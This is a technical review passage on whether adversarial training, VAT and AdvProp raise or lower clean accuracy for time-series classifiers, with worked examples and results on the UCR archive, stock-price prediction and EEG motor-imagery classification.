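For a series of 100 steps with |wₜ| = 0.1 at every step, the absolute weights sum to 10. With a margin of 2 and ε = 0.1, the attack reduces the margin to 1 and raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.313. The gradient approximation gives a loss of only 0.246 because the loss becomes steeper as the margin shrinks.

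This penalty can improve accuracy on new data when the training set is small. Suppose measurements at one wavelength are unrelated to the class and vary within each class with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 14 training spectra per class, the two class averages will typically differ by about 0.08 by chance. A classifier trained in the ordinary way may use this difference. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can close a gap of up to 0.2 by moving both classes towards each other, so an adversarially trained classifier tends to ignore the difference.

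Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy more when the network had more room to overfit. With 240 units per layer, it reduced their digit classifier's test error by 0.10 percentage points. When they enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer, test error was 1.14% with ordinary training and averaged 0.78% over five runs of adversarial training. They also introduced a stopping rule based on adversarial validation error, which may explain part of the larger gain.

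Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ASAT*, argue that giving every step the same budget makes sense for pixels but not for time series, where recent measurements may matter more. They showed that changing measurement t alone by up to ε raises the loss by about ε|gₜ|. They give step t a budget of αₜε, which changes the penalty to ε(α₁|g₁| + … + α_T|g_T|). Setting αₜ by recency is reasonable for predicting the next value, but less so for classifying a heart trace, where the most informative beat can fall anywhere.

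### Noise and weight decay

Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the same 100-step series has a much smaller effect. The noise shifts the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(100 × 0.1²) = 0.1. Upward and downward shifts nearly cancel in the average loss. What remains comes from the curvature of the loss, which is 0.105 at a margin of 2:

average increase ≈ ½ × 0.105 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0005

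The attack raised the loss by 0.186, about 350 times as much as the noise did. The noise penalty also depends on the squared weights and grows with the square of the noise level. Noise can therefore be a useful regulariser if it is large enough, but small noise is an inefficient way to find the directions in which a classifier is fragile.

L1 weight decay adds a penalty of λ‖w‖₁ directly to the loss, regardless of each series' margin. Adversarial training instead subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, so its effect shrinks for series that the classifier already gets right with confidence. In the example, the attack raises the loss by 0.62 for a series on the decision boundary, 0.186 at a margin of 2 and 0.004 at a margin of 6.

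Adversarial training can also reward an increase in the overall size of the weights, which weight decay always penalises. Doubling every weight in the example doubles the margin to 4 and the attacker's effect to 2, so the worst-case loss falls from 0.313 to 0.127. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, describe adversarial training as shifting the data relative to the loss and weight decay as rescaling the loss.

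Goodfellow and colleagues found weight decay much harder to use than adversarial training, which worked well on their digits with ε = 0.25. An L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% training error. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but did not improve accuracy on new digits. Galloway and colleagues had more success using weight decay on a linear classifier of 3s and 7s. They initialised the weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and applied strong L2 weight decay. The error under FGSM was 59%, compared with 99% in the 2014 experiment, but the clean error was 4% instead of 1.6%.

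### Virtual adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct class of each series to compute the loss. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement by using the network's current output in place of the label. Their method, VAT, looks for the perturbation r that changes the output most and penalises the change:

penalty = max over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of D(f(X), f(X + r))

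D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The penalty applies to labelled and unlabelled series alike, and labelled series also contribute the usual loss.

FGSM cannot find r, because D is zero at r = 0 and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero. VAT therefore moves the series a tiny distance in a random direction, computes the gradient of D at that point and rescales it to length ε. In a two-class linear model where p is the probability of one class, D is approximately ½p(1 − p)(w·r)². Its gradient points along w from almost any starting point, so one gradient step finds the worst direction. A random perturbation of the same length has on average 1/T of the effect on D, or one per cent for a series of 100 time steps. One gradient step was also enough in the researchers' experiments with deep networks, so VAT took at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

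On handwritten digits, VAT reduced the test error from 1.11% to 0.64%. Penalising the change under random perturbations reduced it to 0.84%, and adversarial training with an L∞ budget to 0.79%. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, the error was 6.67% without either penalty, 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with VAT. Using the worst-case direction therefore helped, but random perturbations achieved 57% of VAT's gain on the digits and 43% on the photographs. Any claim that adversarial training makes a time-series classifier more accurate needs a comparison with random perturbations of a well-chosen size.

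Goschenhofer, Hvingelby and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Semi-supervised Learning for Time Series Classification*, applied VAT to an FCN on six large datasets, including Crop, ElectricDevices and FordB from the UCR archive. They kept the labels of 50 to 1,000 training series and treated the rest as unlabelled. The table shows the weighted area under the curve, averaged over the six datasets. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking of the classes.

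| Labelled series | FCN alone | FCN with VAT |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.805 | 0.863 |
| 100 | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| 250 | 0.907 | 0.923 |
| 500 | 0.931 | 0.934 |
| 1,000 | 0.937 | 0.940 |

With 50 labels, VAT improved the result on all six datasets. On the movement dataset Pamap2, for example, the result rose from 0.719 to 0.820. With 1,000 labels, VAT made almost no difference. This is what one would expect from a regulariser, but VAT also used thousands of unlabelled series that the FCN alone did not. The experiment does not show how much VAT would help on a dataset as small as Coffee, which has no unlabelled series. Goschenhofer and colleagues chose the settings for both methods with 1,000 labelled validation series, which someone with only 50 labels would not have.

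VAT is still used for time series. *CPDA* (2026), which adapts a classifier to unlabelled data from a new source, uses VAT to keep predictions stable when each series changes slightly, so that wrong guesses about the missing labels do less damage.

### Fragile features that carry real information

Adversarial training makes a classifier ignore small differences between classes, whether or not they arose by chance. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which this must reduce clean accuracy. In that problem, one feature has the correct sign 95% of the time, and many others each carry a signal that is very weak relative to the noise.

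Suppose a classifier can use one strong feature and 900 weak ones. Each weak feature has an average of +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Each is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 1/30, so a classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can shift every weak feature to the average of the other class, and the same classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. Adversarial training favours the strong feature, which gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack, so the classifier becomes robust but loses about five percentage points of clean accuracy.

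More data cannot remove this trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this problem has at most 19% robust accuracy, and that the limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy. Real data may have a similar structure. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Li and Li in which robust features have stronger signals but there are more fragile features.

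Whether adversarial training raises or lowers clean accuracy depends on the size of the training set. Tsipras and colleagues trained image classifiers on increasingly large subsets of their data. With few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than ordinary ones. Larger training sets contain fewer chance patterns for adversarial training to suppress, but it still suppresses fragile features that carry real information.

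### Theory from 2026

Recent theoretical results differ on how general the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is, partly because they cover different kinds of classifier. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) attributes the trade-off in its models entirely to fragile features, and concludes that it would disappear without them. The features responsible are both fragile and useful, so removing them preserves accuracy only if robust features can replace them.

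Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied two-class problems in which the decision boundary can take any shape. They compared the boundary of the best robust classifier with that of the most accurate classifier possible. The distance between the two is at most proportional to ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most proportional to √ε if that boundary has corners. A small budget ε therefore moves the boundary only slightly if the classifier is flexible enough.

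This appears to conflict with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which Morris and colleagues present as a result about linear classifiers, although it covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible because the new bound assumes that the data have continuous densities, which the two-valued strong feature violates. The bound also contains a constant that depends on the data, so it is uninformative when ε is large compared with the differences between the classes. In the 900-feature example, ε is twice the average size of each weak signal.

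Real training sets are also far too small for the guarantee to apply. For a finite sample, the proof requires at least about ε^(−1.5T) training series, ignoring constant factors. With ε = 0.1 and the 24 steps of ItalyPowerDemand, that is 10³⁶ series. The theorem shows that robustness need not reduce accuracy much in principle, but it does not predict what happens to a ResNet trained on a few dozen series.

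A less flexible model can lose accuracy even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer that classifies points from bell-shaped clusters. Apart from one special case, adversarial training with any positive budget keeps clean accuracy a fixed amount below the best possible.

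### The need for data and robust overfitting

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used two Gaussian classes to show why robustness can take more data than accuracy. As an illustration, suppose the classes average +1 and −1 at each of 1,000 time steps, with a standard deviation of 3. A linear classifier that takes its weights from a single training series of the first class is right more than 99% of the time, because the errors in the weights largely cancel. An attacker, however, can exploit every weight, so the effect of an attack grows with the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 2,500 instead of the ideal 1,000, and an attack with ε = 0.4 reduces accuracy to about 50%. Averaging ten training series lowers the sum to about 1,140, which makes accuracy near-perfect even under the same attack.

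The shortage of data here directly reduces robust accuracy. It can also reduce clean accuracy indirectly, if a network bends its boundary around the perturbed versions of a few training series in ways that do not suit new ones. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved that in the same two-class model, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √T can close the gap between clean and robust error. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) also lists unlabelled data as a way to improve the trade-off.

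Networks can also overfit to the attacks used in training, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, they trained image classifiers against PGD and tracked the error on attacked test images. On CIFAR-10, this error reached a minimum of 43.2% soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

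Stopping training early was the best remedy, and weight penalties and data augmentation did no better. With early stopping, a network trained with plain PGD matched the published result for TRADES, which had seemed a clear improvement over PGD. The minimum errors are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues chose them using the test set.

Robust overfitting is a particular risk on the UCR archive, where researchers often train for many hundreds of epochs. Early stopping needs validation data, but setting aside seven of Coffee's 28 training series would remove a quarter of the training set and still give a very noisy estimate. Rice and colleagues saw the error under attack rise, however, so their figures do not show that clean accuracy also falls. Overfitting to a single-step attack can lower clean accuracy, as Mądry and colleagues found with FGSM training at large perturbation budgets.

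### Budgets that make labels wrong

Adversarial training assumes that every series within ε of a training series has the same class. If two series from different classes differ by at most 0.15 at every time step, the series halfway between them is within 0.075 of both. With ε = 0.1, training can present this halfway series with either label. The network's best prediction is then a probability of one half for each class, which gives a loss of 0.69. With ε = 0.15, the attack can turn one original into a copy of the other while keeping the first one's label.

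These conflicts are possible when the largest difference between two series from different classes is less than 2ε. A researcher can check the training set for such pairs before choosing ε, but unseen series may lie closer together. Long series from different classes will often differ by more than 0.2 at some time step, so an ε of 0.1 may be safe for many datasets, but larger values need more care.

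Even without a direct conflict, one budget may not suit every series. Galloway and colleagues criticise fixed budgets because training examples lie at different distances from the boundary, and those distances change as the network learns. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues identified CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could cause it to misclassify. Weakening the training perturbations for these images barely affected robust accuracy, and a suitable reduced budget improved clean accuracy. Weakening them for the other images greatly reduced robustness. Some of the usual loss in clean accuracy may therefore be avoidable.

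### When to expect a gain

Adversarial training is most likely to improve clean accuracy when labelled series are scarce, the network is large enough to overfit, and differences smaller than the perturbation budget are mostly noise. It is more likely to reduce clean accuracy when the training set is large, when fine detail distinguishes the classes, or when the network already fits the training data poorly. Sharing batch-normalisation statistics between clean and adversarial series may also reduce clean accuracy.

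A dataset can meet conditions from both lists. Coffee has very few training series, which favours a gain, but its classes may differ by slight changes in absorption that an attacker with ε = 0.1 could erase. FordA has enough training series to repeat the subset experiment by Tsipras and colleagues on time-series data. If adversarial training helps mainly by suppressing chance patterns, its benefit should shrink as the subsets grow. Comparing several values of ε would show whether the remaining effect depends on fine detail in the signal.

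## Separate batch normalisation and accuracy on the UCR archive

When a network trains on clean and adversarial examples together, both kinds usually pass through the same batch-normalisation layers. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that this sharing causes much of the loss in accuracy on clean examples. Their method, AdvProp, gives the adversarial examples separate batch-normalisation layers.

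### How mixing distorts the statistics

For each filter, batch normalisation turns an output a into

γ · (a − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the batch mean and standard deviation, taken over every time step of every series, and γ and β are the learned scale and offset.

Suppose a filter outputs 1, 3, 1 and 3 on a clean batch, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. On the adversarial versions it outputs 4, 8, 4 and 8, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. The eight values together have a mean of 4 and a variance of 6.5, which is higher than the variance of either batch because the gap between the two means adds to the spread.

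| Outputs | Normalised separately | Normalised together |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: 1 and 3 | −1 and 1 | −1.18 and −0.39 |
| Adversarial: 4 and 8 | −1 and 1 | 0 and 1.57 |

With γ = 1 and β = 0, the ReLU that follows sets both clean values in the last column to zero, so later layers receive the same value for a 1 and a 3. Training could raise β to recover the difference, but the same β would also apply to the adversarial examples.

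Some programs instead pass the two batches through the shared layer one after the other. Each batch then has its own statistics during training, but the stored averages used at test time mix them, giving a mean of 4 and a variance of 2.5. The clean outputs at test time are then −1.90 and −0.63, whereas they were −1 and 1 during training.

### AdvProp step by step

AdvProp keeps two sets of batch-normalisation layers, a main set and an auxiliary set. Each has its own μ, σ, γ and β, while the two sets share all the convolutions and the final layer. One training iteration has four stages:

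1. Draw a clean batch.
2. Attack the network with the auxiliary layers switched on, which gives an adversarial version of each example.
3. Compute the loss on the clean batch with the main layers and the loss on the adversarial batch with the auxiliary layers.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights to reduce the sum.

After training, the network uses only the main layers to classify new data. The auxiliary layers added only 0.5% to the number of weights in one large network, but with a five-step PGD attack, each training iteration takes about seven times as much computation as in ordinary training. When *Fast AdvProp* (2022) limited AdvProp to the same total computation as ordinary training, AdvProp could run for only 15 epochs, and its accuracy fell sharply.

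### The gains on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. It raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2% for EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, and from 84.8% to 85.5% for the larger B8. The B8 result was a record at the time for training without extra data. They also trained four ResNets, deeper relatives of the network used on the UCR archive.

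| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Adversarial, shared layers | 73.5% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| AdvProp | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on all four networks when the batch normalisation layers were shared, and raised it slightly when they were separate. Separate layers mattered much less for the largest EfficientNets. B7 reached 85.1% accuracy even with shared layers, so nearly all of its improvement came from the adversarial examples. For B0, the smallest EfficientNet, AdvProp was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training with shared layers.

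The gain over ordinary training was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 points for those larger than B4. These figures are slightly optimistic because Xie and colleagues reported each EfficientNet's accuracy at the best of several perturbation budgets, which they apparently chose using the same images they used to measure accuracy.

### Statistics or learned scales

The ImageNet results show that separate layers help, but they don't show that distorted statistics were the problem, because AdvProp also separates γ and β. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the two changes individually, separating only the statistics or only γ and β. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The table shows clean accuracy at two training budgets, measured with the layers for clean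 images wherever there were two sets.

| Separate for clean and adversarial images | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1% | 93.7% |
| μ and σ only | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| γ and β only | 94.7% | 94.3% |
| All four | 94.9% | 94.2% |

Separate scales and offsets alone produced almost the whole benefit. Separate statistics alone helped a little at the smaller budget and hurt at the larger one. Zhang and colleagues also found that clean and adversarial images had very similar means and standard deviations when γ and β were the same. Random noise of the same size shifted the statistics about as much as the attack did, although it barely affected accuracy at the smaller budget. The two batches in the worked example are therefore probably much further apart than real ones.

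Their explanation is that the network is learning two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness to attack, and needs a few weights for each. If a filter responds to a fragile feature, the auxiliary layers can set its γ near zero while the main layers keep using it. This would explain why clean accuracy is preserved.

It would also explain why AdvProp gives no useful protection. At the smaller budget, the network with the main layers classified 0.1% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. With the auxiliary layers, it classified 46.2% correctly, but its clean accuracy was 82.8%. A classifier trained with AdvProp for accuracy is therefore likely to remain easy to fool.

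### The test on 85 UCR datasets

Ismail Fawaz tried AdvProp on the 85-dataset version of the archive in his 2020 thesis. Adversarial training with shared batch normalisation layers gave significantly lower clean accuracy than AdvProp, and he concluded that separate layers were necessary to avoid losing accuracy. However, AdvProp was not significantly more accurate than ordinary training. He called these results preliminary, but the chapter's conclusion says that AdvProp could improve generalisation, which is more than the comparison supports.

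The thesis does not specify the network, attack, perturbation budget or batch size for this experiment. The attacks in the same chapter used the 11-layer ResNet and ε = 0.1, and elsewhere in the thesis this network trained on batches of 16 series. These are the most likely settings, but the missing details make the result hard to reproduce.

AdvProp could have raised accuracy on some datasets and lowered it on others, even though the difference across the archive was not significant. In the same chapter, gains and losses cancelled in this way when Ismail Fawaz created extra training series by averaging similar ones after aligning them with DTW. This raised accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction, which has only 16 training series, from 30% to 96%, but accuracy fell on 30 other datasets and the overall difference was not significant (p > 0.41).

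*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial* (2020) reports a similar pattern in medical images. Separate normalisation removed the accuracy loss from adversarial training but gave no significant gain over ordinary training, even with comparatively small training sets. The result on the UCR archive may therefore not be specific to time series.

### Why the gain may be missing

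Nobody appears to have tested why AdvProp brought no clear gain on the UCR archive, so the possible reasons are conjectures of varying plausibility.

The gain may exist but be too small to detect. An improvement of 0.7 percentage points amounts to about 350 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, but only a fifth of one series in Coffee's test set. Pooling 85 datasets makes a consistent gain easier to detect, but Ismail Fawaz found that the ResNet's accuracy varies considerably with its random starting weights, which could hide an effect of this size. Repeating both kinds of training with many different starting weights would help show whether there is a gain.

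Small training sets do not obviously explain the failure, since they should in principle favour a regulariser. AdvProp may fail because it creates only series within ε of existing ones. Slightly perturbing 28 coffee spectra does not show the network what a new sample would look like. The averaged series for DiatomSizeReduction could differ much more from the originals, which may be why they helped so much on that dataset.

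Small batches are a weaker explanation, because AdvProp's main layers receive as many clean series per batch as they would in ordinary training. Statistics from 16 series are noisy, since the standard error of a filter's mean output is a quarter of the standard deviation between series. This noise could matter indirectly, by making the attack on the auxiliary layers less precise.

The ResNet is also small, with about 500,000 weights, a tenth as many as EfficientNet-B0, and AdvProp helped small networks least on ImageNet. But relative to its training data, the ResNet is much larger. It has about 18,000 weights for each training series in Coffee, while EfficientNet-B8 has about 70 for each training photograph. If AdvProp works by preventing overfitting, it could help the ResNet a lot. Training wider and narrower versions on the same datasets would show whether network size affects how much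 AdvProp helps.

If the experiment used a single perturbation budget for every dataset, that is probably the most serious problem. On ImageNet, raising the training budget from 1/255 to 4/255 of the brightness range lowered B0's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.1%, which cancelled the whole gain from AdvProp. The UCR datasets differ far more from one another than ImageNet's photographs do, so one budget is unlikely to suit them all. Choosing ε separately for each dataset would be fairer to AdvProp, but it requires holding out validation data, and many of these datasets have little to spare.

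### Later evidence

There seems to be no later test of AdvProp on the UCR archive, including in 2025 and 2026. The recent clean accuracies in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* and *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* come from other forms of adversarial training.

The closest later experiment, in *Disentangled Training with Adversarial Examples For Robust Small-footprint Keyword Spotting* (2024), trained a small convolutional network to detect spoken phrases such as "volume up". The training set had about 230,000 recordings, far more than any UCR dataset. Each input was a grid of 40 frequency bands by 90 time steps, which is closer to an image than to a univariate series. The table shows the share of genuine phrases that the network missed when it was set to accept 1% of other sounds.

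| Training | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with noisy and masked copies | 6.28% | 11.98% |
| Adversarial, shared layers | 6.20% | 10.04% |
| AdvProp | 5.77% | 8.59% |
| Separate layers for every kind of training data | 4.98% | 7.15% |

Adversarial training did no harm here even with shared layers, and AdvProp improved on it in both tests. In the last row, the noisy and masked copies also have their own layers. Part of the further improvement in that row may have nothing to do with adversarial examples, because the researchers did not report a version with separate layers and no attack. Adding more auxiliary layers does not always help: a version with a separate set for each of several attack strengths missed 7.47% of phrases in moderate noise, more than ordinary training did. The best ε was 0.2 on this dataset and 0.1 on a public collection of spoken commands, which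 supports choosing ε separately for each dataset.

These tests measured performance under changed conditions rather than the usual clean accuracy. The researchers added types of noise absent from training, and trained on American accents but tested on others. AdvProp's gains on ImageNet were also largest under changed conditions. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, it raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%, ten times its gain on the ordinary test. Most UCR test sets come from the same source as their training sets, so they could fail to show a benefit that appears only when the sensor, person or background noise changes.

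## Effects on accuracy for stock prices, brain signals and radar

AdvProp did not clearly improve clean accuracy on the UCR archive, but studies of other time series report gains from adversarial training, ranging from a fraction of a percentage point to more than nine points. Most of these studies changed something else at the same time, so the baseline used to measure each gain matters more than its size.

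### Stock prices: perturbing the last layer

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, predicted whether a share price would rise or fall the next day. They reasoned that a recorded price is one sample of a value that changes all day, so a model should give the same answer for slightly different prices. Ordinary training did not achieve this. The loss fell steadily on the training data but only fluctuated around its starting value on later, unseen data.

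Their network, the attentive LSTM (ALSTM), reads 11 features per day, such as the ratio of the opening to the closing price, for between 2 and 15 days. An attention layer computes a weighted average of the LSTM's hidden states. The network joins this average to the final hidden state to form a list of numbers e, and computes a score

s = w·e + b

A positive score s predicts a rise. Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·s), where y is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall.

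The adversarial version, Adv-ALSTM, perturbs e instead of the prices. Feng and colleagues wanted to avoid the extra computation of passing gradients back through every time step, and the uncontrolled interactions between perturbations on different days. The perturbation is one gradient step with an L2 norm of ε. The training objective is the ordinary loss plus the loss on the perturbed e, weighted by β.

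The two test collections were ACL18, with 88 US stocks from 2014 and 2015, and KDD17, with 50 stocks from 2007 to 2016. The table shows mean accuracy over five runs.

| Training | ACL18 | KDD17 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 53.18% | 51.62% |
| ALSTM, ordinary | 54.90% | 51.94% |
| ALSTM, random perturbations | 55.08% | 52.43% |
| Adv-ALSTM | 57.20% | 53.05% |

Adversarial training added 2.30 percentage points of accuracy on ACL18 and 1.11 on KDD17, while random perturbations added 0.18 and 0.49. The larger gains may come from the worst-case direction of the perturbation, from where it enters the model, or both, because the random version perturbed the input features and Adv-ALSTM perturbed e.

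Random perturbations of e would have been a poor control too, because of how the hinge loss works. Whenever y·s is below 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to e is −y·w. The perturbation is then −εy·w/‖w‖₂, which is the same for every rising stock and the exact opposite for every falling one, whatever the prices were. It lowers y·s by exactly ε‖w‖₂. If ε is 0.05 and ‖w‖₂ is 2, every example loses 0.1. The clean and adversarial losses for one example add up to

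(1 + β)(1 − y·s) + βε‖w‖₂

The scores that Feng and colleagues plotted for Adv-ALSTM lie roughly between −0.6 and 0.6, so y·s was nearly always below 1. If this also held during training, Adv-ALSTM amounts to ordinary training with two small changes. It weights the loss 1 + β times as heavily relative to the weight decay and adds a penalty on the last layer's weights.

The most informative baseline would be an ordinary ALSTM with these two changes, trained without adversarial examples. The researchers tuned the ordinary network's weight decay only in factors of ten, so a better value may lie between the ones they tried. They report that weight decay did not improve the validation loss, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But they tried only three strengths in that test, and they applied the penalty to all the weights, not just the last layer's.

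The size of the gain is also uncertain. The standard deviation between runs of the ordinary ALSTM was 0.7 points on both collections, and the gain on KDD17 is only about one and a half times that. The standard deviation also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test period. The ACL18 test covers three months, or about 64 trading days, and shares tend to rise and fall together, so 88 predictions for the same day provide much less evidence than 88 independent ones. KDD17 is a better test because it covers a full year, and the gain there was half as large as on ACL18.

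Both datasets also leave out days when a price moved by less than about half a per cent. An investor cannot identify those days in advance, so the accuracies do not translate directly into trading results.

Adv-ALSTM was also more robust to perturbations of e. Under these attacks, the relative fall in the ordinary network's accuracy was 4.31 times as large as Adv-ALSTM's. An outsider can change only prices, however, so the result does not show that Adv-ALSTM would withstand manipulated market data.

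### Trading volume: scaling the perturbation

ASAT, the method of Zhang and colleagues that gives each measurement its own perturbation budget αᵢε, perturbs the inputs themselves. One version sets αᵢ by recency. The main version sets it from the data:

αᵢ = (|xᵢ|/|gᵢ|) / C

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to measurement xᵢ, and C is the largest value of |xᵢ|/|gᵢ| in the series, so the largest αᵢ is 1. Large measurements may change more, on the assumption that they vary more between the training and test periods. Measurements with a steep gradient may change less, so that a few of them do not dominate training.

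This rule makes the attack much weaker at a given ε. For example, if two measurements both equal 1 and have gradients of 0.5 and 0.01, their ratios are 2 and 100, so α is 0.02 for the first and 1 for the second. With an L∞ limit, each measurement raises the loss by about 0.01ε, for a total of 0.02ε. Ordinary adversarial training would raise it by 0.51ε. A single measurement with almost no influence can therefore reduce how much all the others can change. Zhang and colleagues searched for the best ε, which can compensate for this on average but not for each series.

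The |xᵢ| term also needs care with other data. In a z-normalised heart trace, it would allow large changes at the peaks and almost none where the trace crosses its mean. For log prices, |xᵢ| depends on the currency unless the data are normalised first.

Training averages the loss over the clean series and its perturbed version after each attack step, with one to three steps in total. The task was regression rather than classification. The models predicted the logarithm of trading volume for 500 Tokyo stocks, in hourly or five-minute slots, from earlier prices and volumes. They were trained on data from 2017 and tested on data from January and February 2018. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

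| Model | Hourly: ordinary | Hourly: adversarial | Hourly: ASAT | Five-minute: ordinary | Five-minute: adversarial | Five-minute: ASAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.227 | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.808 | 0.677 | 0.671 |
| LSTM | 0.223 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.801 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Transformer | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.626 |

ASAT had the lowest error in all six cases, but it clearly improved on ordinary adversarial training only for the transformer. For the linear model, ordinary adversarial training produced nearly all of the gain, and for the LSTM the differences were very small.

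For comparison, a much simpler forecast, the average volume in the same time slot over the previous 20 days, has an error of 0.249 on the hourly data and 0.700 on the five-minute data. Zhang and colleagues write that all three models beat this average, but on the five-minute data the ordinary linear model and LSTM were clearly worse, and the LSTM stayed worse even with ASAT.

The 20-day average correctly predicted whether volume would rise or fall from the previous slot 71.0% of the time on hourly data and 70.9% on five-minute data. ASAT raised the transformer's accuracy from 71.1% to 72.6% on hourly data and from 69.5% to 71.2% on five-minute data. Most of the gain on five-minute data brought the transformer level with the 20-day average, which involves no training.

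The linear model's hourly error also varied surprisingly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.019, even though the best solution under squared error does not depend on the starting weights. Adversarial training reduced the standard deviation to 0.003. The ordinary models had probably not finished training after five epochs, or had stopped at an unlucky point. Part of the gain may therefore come from steadier optimisation rather than better use of the data. Solving for the linear weights directly would quickly settle this.

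### Aligning brain signals

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Brain-computer interfaces use it to control devices. In a common task called motor imagery, a person imagines moving a hand, both feet or the tongue, and a classifier predicts which from a few seconds of EEG. Each trial is a multivariate series with one channel per electrode.

Adversarial training has a poor record on accuracy with brain signals. *Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) evaluated five versions of the method on three EEG datasets. *PAT* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2024) cites that study and a later benchmark as evidence that such defences improve robustness but often lower accuracy on clean trials.

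EEG also differs greatly from person to person, and from one session to the next. Euclidean alignment reduces these differences before training. Wu (2025), in *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review by one of the method's developers, gives the two formulas. For N trials X₁, …, X_N from one person, each a matrix with one row per channel,

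R = (X₁X₁ᵀ + X₂X₂ᵀ + … + X_N X_Nᵀ) / N

aligned Xₙ = R^(−1/2) Xₙ

R is the average covariance matrix, which records how strong each channel is and how closely the channels vary together. After the transformation, every person's average covariance matrix is the identity matrix, so all channels have the same average strength and, on average, no two are correlated.

Suppose a headset has two channels and R = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]. Then R^(−1/2) = [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]]. A signal that raises both channels by 1 becomes a rise of 1/3 in each, while a signal that raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1 is unchanged. This person's channels mostly move together, so alignment shrinks the shared movement and makes the difference between the channels easier to see. Another person with weaker shared activity would have a different R, but both people's aligned trials would be on the same scale.

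Alignment needs no class labels, but it does need suitable data. Wu tested EEGNet, a compact convolutional network, on people whose recordings were not in the training set. With two classes, it scored 49.3% on raw EEG and 48.0% after alignment, both no better than guessing. Filtering the EEG to keep only frequencies from 8 to 30 hertz before aligning it raised the score to 66.3%. Raw EEG contains large disturbances that can dominate R, which would explain why alignment alone did not help. But the comparison does not include filtering without alignment, so we cannot tell how much each step contributed.

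Other groups have tested alignment separately. Wu cites experiments by Kostas and Rudzicz in which alignment raised accuracy on a four-class task from 61.5% to 70.4%. Wu also cites a systematic evaluation by Junqueira and colleagues that found a 4.3% gain for networks trained on several people.

### Adversarial training after alignment

In 2024, Chen, Wang and Wu combined the two methods as alignment-based adversarial training, or ABAT. It has four steps:

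1. Compute R separately for each person or session.
2. Transform each trial with the matrix from its own group.
3. Train the classifier on PGD examples computed from the aligned trials.
4. Align each new trial in the same way before classifying it.

The table shows EEGNet's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) for four-class motor imagery, where guessing would score 25%.

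| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without alignment | 60.78% | about 56% |
| With alignment | 69.79% | up to 73.28% |

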